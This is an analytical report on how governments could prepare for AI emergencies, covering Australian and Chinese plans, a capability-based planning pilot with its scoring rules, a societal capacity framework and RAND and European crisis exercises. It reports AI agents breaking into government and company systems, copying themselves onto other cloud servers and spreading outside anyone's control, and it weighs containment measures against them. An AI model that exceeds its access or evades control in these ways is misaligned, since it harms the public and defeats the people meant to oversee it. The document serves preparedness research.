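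The case supports part of the prediction, since officials fell back on cyber procedures and missed the wider questions. But an intruder had entered government computers, so the cyber team was the right one to remove it. The case supports adding AI steps to the cyber plan more clearly than replacing it.

The review was not independent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the bodies that ran it with PM&C included Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. These bodies had little reason to exaggerate their failures, which makes the review's criticism of the government's own processes more believable, but they might also have been gentler than an outsider.

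On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It will consider making AI companies report safety incidents by a fixed deadline, and will look at options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These measures should give officials earlier notice and companies a stronger reason to be careful, but they do not settle who runs the response. On that question, PM&C concludes that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyberattacks, and that every agency that leads on a hazard needs to reassess its plans. So far, then, Australia is revising its general system more than adding a separate plan for AI.

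### Whether AI needs its own plan

The main argument for naming AI in emergency plans is that it makes someone responsible. In China, the department that writes a specialised emergency plan must also schedule regular exercises for it, and superiors can discipline officials who fail to write a required plan or hold the exercises. These duties would apply if AI had its own plan. China's mention of AI in a monitoring list does not trigger them, so it lacks most of the benefit of naming AI. Similarly, a hazard listed in Australia's framework gets a minister, a coordinating department and a plan.

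The argument for a general plan, which also underlies Britain's all-hazards approach, is that most emergency work, such as keeping a hospital's generators running, does not depend on the cause. If a country instead wrote a separate plan for every combination of ten consequences, such as blackouts and water shortages, and five causes, such as storms and AI agents, it would need 50 plans, and most would soon be out of date.

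Another weakness of a separate AI plan is that someone has to know AI is involved before using it. Hugging Face spent days responding to a break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. In Australia, officials knew an AI agent was involved but still could not decide whether the case was unusual. A plan that starts only when a minister declares an "AI crisis" could go unused during the hours when it would help most.

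However, a general plan does leave out some tasks, nearly all of which concern stopping the source of the harm.

| Task | In a typical general plan? | What officials need to arrange first |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping hospitals running in a blackout | Yes | Generators and fuel |
| Restoring hacked computers | Yes, in the cyber plan | Backups and technicians |
| Finding out whose agent it is | Partly | A promise from developers to check their own records within hours |
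| Reaching a developer at night | No | The number of a duty officer with authority to stop a model |
| Restricting a model or returning to an older version | No | A rule on who may ask or order it, and a list of services that rely on the model |
| Cutting off computing power | No | Contacts at cloud companies, and knowledge of what else runs on the same servers |
| Looking for copies elsewhere | No | An agreed way to alert all large cloud companies at once |
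| Getting help from another government | Partly | A named counterpart, above all in the United States |

The difficulty of cutting off an AI agent's computing power shows why these arrangements cannot wait. If an agent were running in a Sydney data centre, the operator might be able to disconnect the customer's account in minutes, but only if it knew which account to disconnect and trusted the person asking. Shutting down the whole data centre might also stop a bank's payments. If the agent had already copied itself to a second company's servers, neither step would stop it unless that company acted too. The Strategist points out that Australia's critical infrastructure law does not treat the computers that run frontier AI as a distinct source of risk, so officials may not have a working relationship with the people they would need to call.

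The best design is probably a general plan with a short AI annex that officials can add to the plan for any emergency. The ten consequences and five causes above would then need ten plans and five annexes, or 15 documents. One office would maintain the AI annex, keep its phone numbers current and rehearse it. That office would not take over from the health or energy department. It could start work as soon as anyone suspected that AI was involved, since calling a developer to ask takes little effort. The Chinese cyberspace office and Australia's Department of Home Affairs are the obvious candidates, because each already coordinates the response to cyber incidents.

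Organisers of an exercise for such an annex should present it at first as an ordinary blackout, without telling the players that an AI agent caused it. They could then time how long it takes someone to ask whether AI was involved, and check whether anyone at the developer answers the phone.

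## Testing what a government could do across many AI crises

No government can maintain every power, team and piece of equipment that might help in an AI emergency. Officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues, five researchers in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, tested an alternative called capability-based planning. They wrote a varied set of AI crisis scenarios, worked out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and looked for abilities that would help in many of them. Their pilot was small, so its results are weak evidence, but a government could repeat the method with more people.

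### Why likelihood is a poor guide to AI crises

Ranking risks by likelihood works fairly well for floods, because rivers have long records. There are almost no records of AI crises, and experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how soon AI will reach given abilities. Suppose one panel gave an escaped AI agent a 0.01% chance of shutting down British hospitals within five years, and another gave it 10%. On the National Risk Register's five-band scale, the risk would fall in the lowest band (under 0.2%) by the first estimate and the second highest (5–25%) by the second. How much the government spent on preparing would then depend mostly on which panel officials believed.

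Mengesha and colleagues add that even the most likely scenario seldom happens as written, so equipment bought for it may not suit the real event. They give Britain's influenza plan as an example.

They write that the British assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, which is only partly right. The two-year period applies only to malicious threats, and the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* shows that officials were already assessing other risks over five years in 2023. The two-year figure may come from an older version, since the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which examined the 2019 assessment, describes the public register as covering the next two years.

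The UK government's guide to the 2026 register does not mention a 1-in-100,000 floor either. It leaves "highly unlikely extremes" out of each scenario, but its lowest band has no lower limit. That band would include a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which has about a 0.005% chance of happening in five years. The classified assessment might still have a floor that the guide omits.

These corrections do little to weaken the argument, because Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, so an escaped agent stays off the list whatever the time horizon.

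### How the pilot works

Capability-based planning began in defence, and governments have since used it for civil emergencies. American officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s and used them to list what the country should be able to do. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment does something similar. Mengesha and colleagues think both would work for AI, given a broad enough set of AI scenarios.

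One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to act. They can ask these questions without knowing when such an event might happen or how likely it is.

The pilot covers four classes of crisis. The researchers varied each class along three yes-or-no axes to avoid choosing only the scenarios that came easily to mind.

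| Class of crisis | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have or run the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that person or body authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that person or body authorised to use the AI this way? | Do only a few people have or run the AI? |
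| Cyber harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people have or run the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The cyber class, for example, can include both a gang's deliberate attack and an accident caused by an agent that nobody told to attack anything. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so the researchers evidently did not fill every combination. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they preferred the more severe.

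They define a capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "compute" means cutting off the computers an AI system runs on, while "contain" applied to "deployment" means stopping the use of a model already in service. Their list has 65 such pairs.

Raters then judge each capability in each scenario on five criteria. The first three are gates, with a yes-or-no answer, and the other two are three-point scales:

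- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government set it up in time without having prepared?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it?
- Effectiveness: from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis).
- Side effects: from 1 (it costs only money and effort) to 3 (the harm lasts for years, or falls on people who faced little of the original risk).

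Scoring effectiveness and damage separately is sensible because shutting down a data centre can be both very effective and very damaging, and averaging the two scores would make it look mediocre.

The ratings also depend on when the government acts. Closing an agent's cloud account might end the crisis on the first day but achieve almost nothing after the agent has copied itself to ten other companies. Raters therefore go through a scenario step by step and rate the capability at the first moment that meets three conditions: the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target.

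This assumption may be too generous in some cases. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the test and let the test continue, so well-meaning people can have a warning and still not act on it. The assumption also fits badly with some crises over concentrated power, since the government itself might be abusing AI.

### Computing the no-regret rule

Once the ratings exist, a government needs a rule for turning them into priorities. Under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues call "no-regret", a capability scores one point for every scenario in which it helps without causing severe side effects. For a capability *c*, with *s* standing for each scenario in turn:

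R(*c*) = |{ *s* : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 }|

The upright bars mean "the number of". A is 1 if the capability applies in that scenario and 0 otherwise, E is the capability's effectiveness, and X is its side effects.

The table applies the rule to two capabilities. All the scenarios and ratings in it are invented.

| Invented scenario | Reaching AI developers at any hour | Shutting down a data centre |
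|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent spreads through a data centre | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: counts | A = 1, E = 3, X = 2: counts |
| Criminals attack hospitals with an open-weight model on their own computers | A = 1, E = 1, X = 1: does not count | A = 0: does not count |
| An attacker who got advice from a chatbot releases a virus | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: counts | A = 0: does not count |
| A faulty AI system mismanages the power grid | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: counts | A = 1, E = 2, X = 3: does not count |
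| **R** | **3** | **1** |

Calling the developer does not count in the second scenario because the developer cannot recall a model that criminals have already downloaded. Shutting down the data centre does not count in the fourth because the site also serves hospitals in another region that the grid fault would not have affected.

A different rule can reverse the ranking. The pilot's "decisive-only" rule counts a scenario only if effectiveness is 3 and side effects are at most 2. The data centre shutdown would still score 1, but the phone calls would score 0. In choosing between these rules, a government decides whether to favour modest help in many crises or decisive help in a few.

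The pilot compares five rules. One of the others admits only capabilities whose only drawbacks are the money and effort they require (E ≥ 2, X = 1). Another counts the scenarios in which a capability helps and has no substitute. The last makes the same count but only for existential scenarios, the most severe level.

None of the rules includes cost. An up-to-date list of phone numbers and a billion-pound vaccine stockpile could get the same ratings, because the lowest level on the side-effects scale is "money and effort", whatever the amount. A finance ministry would have to add the cost of each capability before using the ranking to set a budget.

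### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so their pilot covered about 364 of the 1,820 possible pairs of capability and scenario across 28 scenarios. They did the rating themselves, and no capability got more than two ratings. They also tried having language models do some of the rating, which could save a great deal of time, but someone would first have to check the models' ratings against those of experts. They say they consider the specific results tentative.

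Coordination, in the form of mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other governments, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Under it, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in service counted in 32%, the highest share.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if rankings stay this stable, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. Some of the stability comes from how the rules are defined, though. Every scenario that counts under the decisive-only rule or the money-and-effort rule also counts under no-regret. Rules that overlap this much will tend to produce similar rankings even if the ratings are poor. The case for coordination is still good, mainly because it requires few resources. Naming a lead office for each kind of crisis, as Mengesha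 and colleagues recommend, would waste little even if the ranking turned out to be wrong.

The pilot also looked at how much a government could improvise. Twelve of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could set up in time was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological cases and 36% for cyber cases. This pattern is plausible because health agencies and cyber response teams already exist, while few officials have had to stop an AI system.

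Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, having most of the set may be worth little. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work in only about 28% of such crises. The no-regret rule cannot show this because it scores each capability separately. A government could buy the top three capabilities and still fail in a crisis that required all 12. For loss of control, it would make more sense to compare whole packages.

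The figure of 12 is also the most doubtful result, because raters had to judge that nothing could replace a capability in a kind of crisis that has never happened. OpenAI ended the Hugging Face incident by switching off its own agents, which required little from any government except, ideally, an earlier warning. The pilot's scenarios are much more severe, but the incident shows that some losses of control have a simple remedy if someone finds the source in time.

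When the researchers compared existential scenarios with globally catastrophic ones, four of the capabilities, all forms of containment, were needed only in the existential scenarios. This doesn't show that containment is useful only against existential threats, because the comparison leaves out national-scale crises, and cutting off an agent's computers would obviously help in many of those.

In one scenario, about winning a race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), no capability was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that either their list of capabilities has a gap or the problem does not call for an emergency response. The second explanation seems likely, since a race lasts for years and governments would have to deal with it through treaties and ordinary policy.

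### How the choice of scenarios shapes the ranking

The pilot gives every scenario equal weight to avoid forecasting, but whoever writes the scenarios still decides how much each type of crisis counts by choosing how many scenarios to give it. Of the 15 American planning scenarios from the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. A capability that helped only against terrorists could therefore count in 12 scenarios, while one that helped only after natural disasters could count in three at most, regardless of how often hurricanes actually occur.

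The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose an official adds three scenarios in which a hostile foreign company runs an agent in a domestic data centre and ignores all calls. Reaching developers would still score 3, but shutting down a data centre would rise to 4 and rank first, even though the original ratings had not changed.

Mengesha and colleagues accept this point. Their axes make the bias visible but don't remove it. A full grid would give concentration of power as much weight as cyberattacks, and in half of its loss-of-control scenarios AI would have begun to improve itself. The preference for severe scenarios skews the set further towards extreme cases.

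As a check, the researchers compared their scenarios with the five futures that the Government Office for Science published in 2026. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the five, but the scenarios fitted "Take-off", a future of rapid progress, much better than "Slow Burn". This tilt towards rapid progress may be reasonable given how fast AI advanced in 2026, but it is still a forecast.

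The researchers did not weight the scenarios because doing so would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to escape. Officials could still test different weights without agreeing on how likely any scenario is. They could calculate the ranking several times, for example once with cyber scenarios counting double and once with loss of control counting half, and put most trust in the capabilities that stay near the top.

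A ranking would also go out of date. The American list from the 2000s still reflected the terrorist threats of its time long after they had changed, so Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revise the scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear. Their method does not specify those signs or when a government should start spending.

### Measuring a society as well as its government

The pilot assumes a "generically competent" government and does not examine any real country's capabilities. By contrast, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses published statistics to estimate how well a whole society, including its government, businesses, hospitals and workforce, would withstand AI-related harm.

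The framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more serious, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity means the resources for responding to a shock and recovering soon afterwards. Adaptive capacity means longer-term measures that reduce the risk or prepare for it. Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to two risks in Australia, and the table shows some of their findings.

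| | Chemical or biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had suffered an attack, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had held training for such an attack in the past year | 1.8 million software developers on the website GitHub, as a stand-in for the number of security specialists |
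| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA | 15% of government bodies met the required security standards in 2024 |

The numbers suggest some useful improvements, such as getting more government bodies to meet the security standards they already have, but they don't show whether Australia is ready, because Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline for how much readiness is enough. Some of the measures are also poor. One relies on developers on GitHub, most of whom are not security specialists, and another is a B minus that the AI model Claude gave one of Australia's emergency plans. Many of the health figures come from the Global Health Security Index, which was so misleading about Britain and the United States before Covid-19.

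Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it. This is a serious gap because the pilot found governments least able to improvise in loss-of-control crises.

The two methods would be more useful together. For example, the pilot might show that moving patients between hospitals helps in many scenarios, and the framework would show whether the country had spare beds for them.

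### What officials lacked in AI crisis exercises

Exercises provide a different kind of evidence because participants must decide what to do without having read the whole scenario. The United States held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CISA did not disclose the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), so outsiders could learn little from the exercise. RAND, an American research organisation, and its European branch later ran two series of exercises and published findings from them.

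*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same two-hour exercise, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

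The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. They wanted to confront China and guard against a move on Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if the attacker was a rogue AI system. The government could not do both. This exposes a weakness in the pilot, because its raters know from the start which crisis they are judging, while real officials may not know for the first week. A capability that helps in one scenario could do great damage if officials have misidentified the crisis.

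The players therefore looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, and they also called these "no-regret". Their list included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre may be a good idea whether the attacker is China or an AI agent, but the pilot's definition of "no-regret" would exclude it if this severely harmed hospitals that depended on the site.

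Across the four runs, the players wanted several things that they thought the government lacked:

- a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system and find out whose it was;
- the means to shut down particular robots, vehicles or control systems without shutting down all of them;
- backups for critical infrastructure;
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI agent.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The findings are therefore better evidence of what informed people think is missing than of how a real administration would behave.

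The European exercises came closer to testing real governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, organised with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

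Because nobody had agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not tell which critical systems to protect first because their agencies had never assessed how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, and a rating of capabilities would not reveal that pressure.

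Both series support the pilot's finding that coordination matters, but they are not fully independent of it. Mengesha and colleagues drew their list of capabilities partly from earlier proposals for AI emergencies, including RAND's. The exercises also tested how participants discussed a response more than whether they could carry it out, since nobody had to trace an actual agent.

Smith and colleagues have suggested a better test, in which some players in future runs could identify the attacker quickly, to see whether this helps. If those players handled the crisis no better than the others, a government would have a reason to spend its money on something else.

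### Whether response networks can wait for the crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but "rarely create them from scratch". This suggests that officials have reason to build contacts with AI companies and foreign governments now, even if people tend to find one another once a crisis begins. Mengesha and colleagues cite the study for something closer to the opposite of its main finding, that response networks formed during the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid-19 rather than before them.

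In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries supported failing banks using staff, legal powers and ways of reaching one another that they already had. Governments afterwards replaced an existing forum with the Financial Stability Board, to watch for new dangers. During Covid-19, the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response, and countries mostly acted on their own.

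WannaCry is the strongest example in favor of improvisation. Security companies and Britain's recently founded NCSC shared information through informal contacts, which Wilkinson and colleagues call agile and effective. That seems too generous, because many hospitals had no such contacts, and some NHS trusts shut down their own systems when no central advice reached them in time.

The study strengthens the pilot's case for preparing early, because officials most need to build in advance the networks that may not form in time during a crisis. However, three cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The financial crisis also hit all the major economies at once, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. The United States would have much less reason to hurry if an AI agent escaped from an American company and damaged only British hospitals.

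Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before they are needed. In 2016, for example, countries agreed to cut their use of certain refrigerant gases fairly quickly once the politics allowed it, because an American-led draft had been ready for years. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal duties in a crisis, and allied countries to form joint teams of technical experts.

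In a first agreement on AI agents, each government could promise only to question its own country's developers whenever another government reports an attack by an unknown agent.
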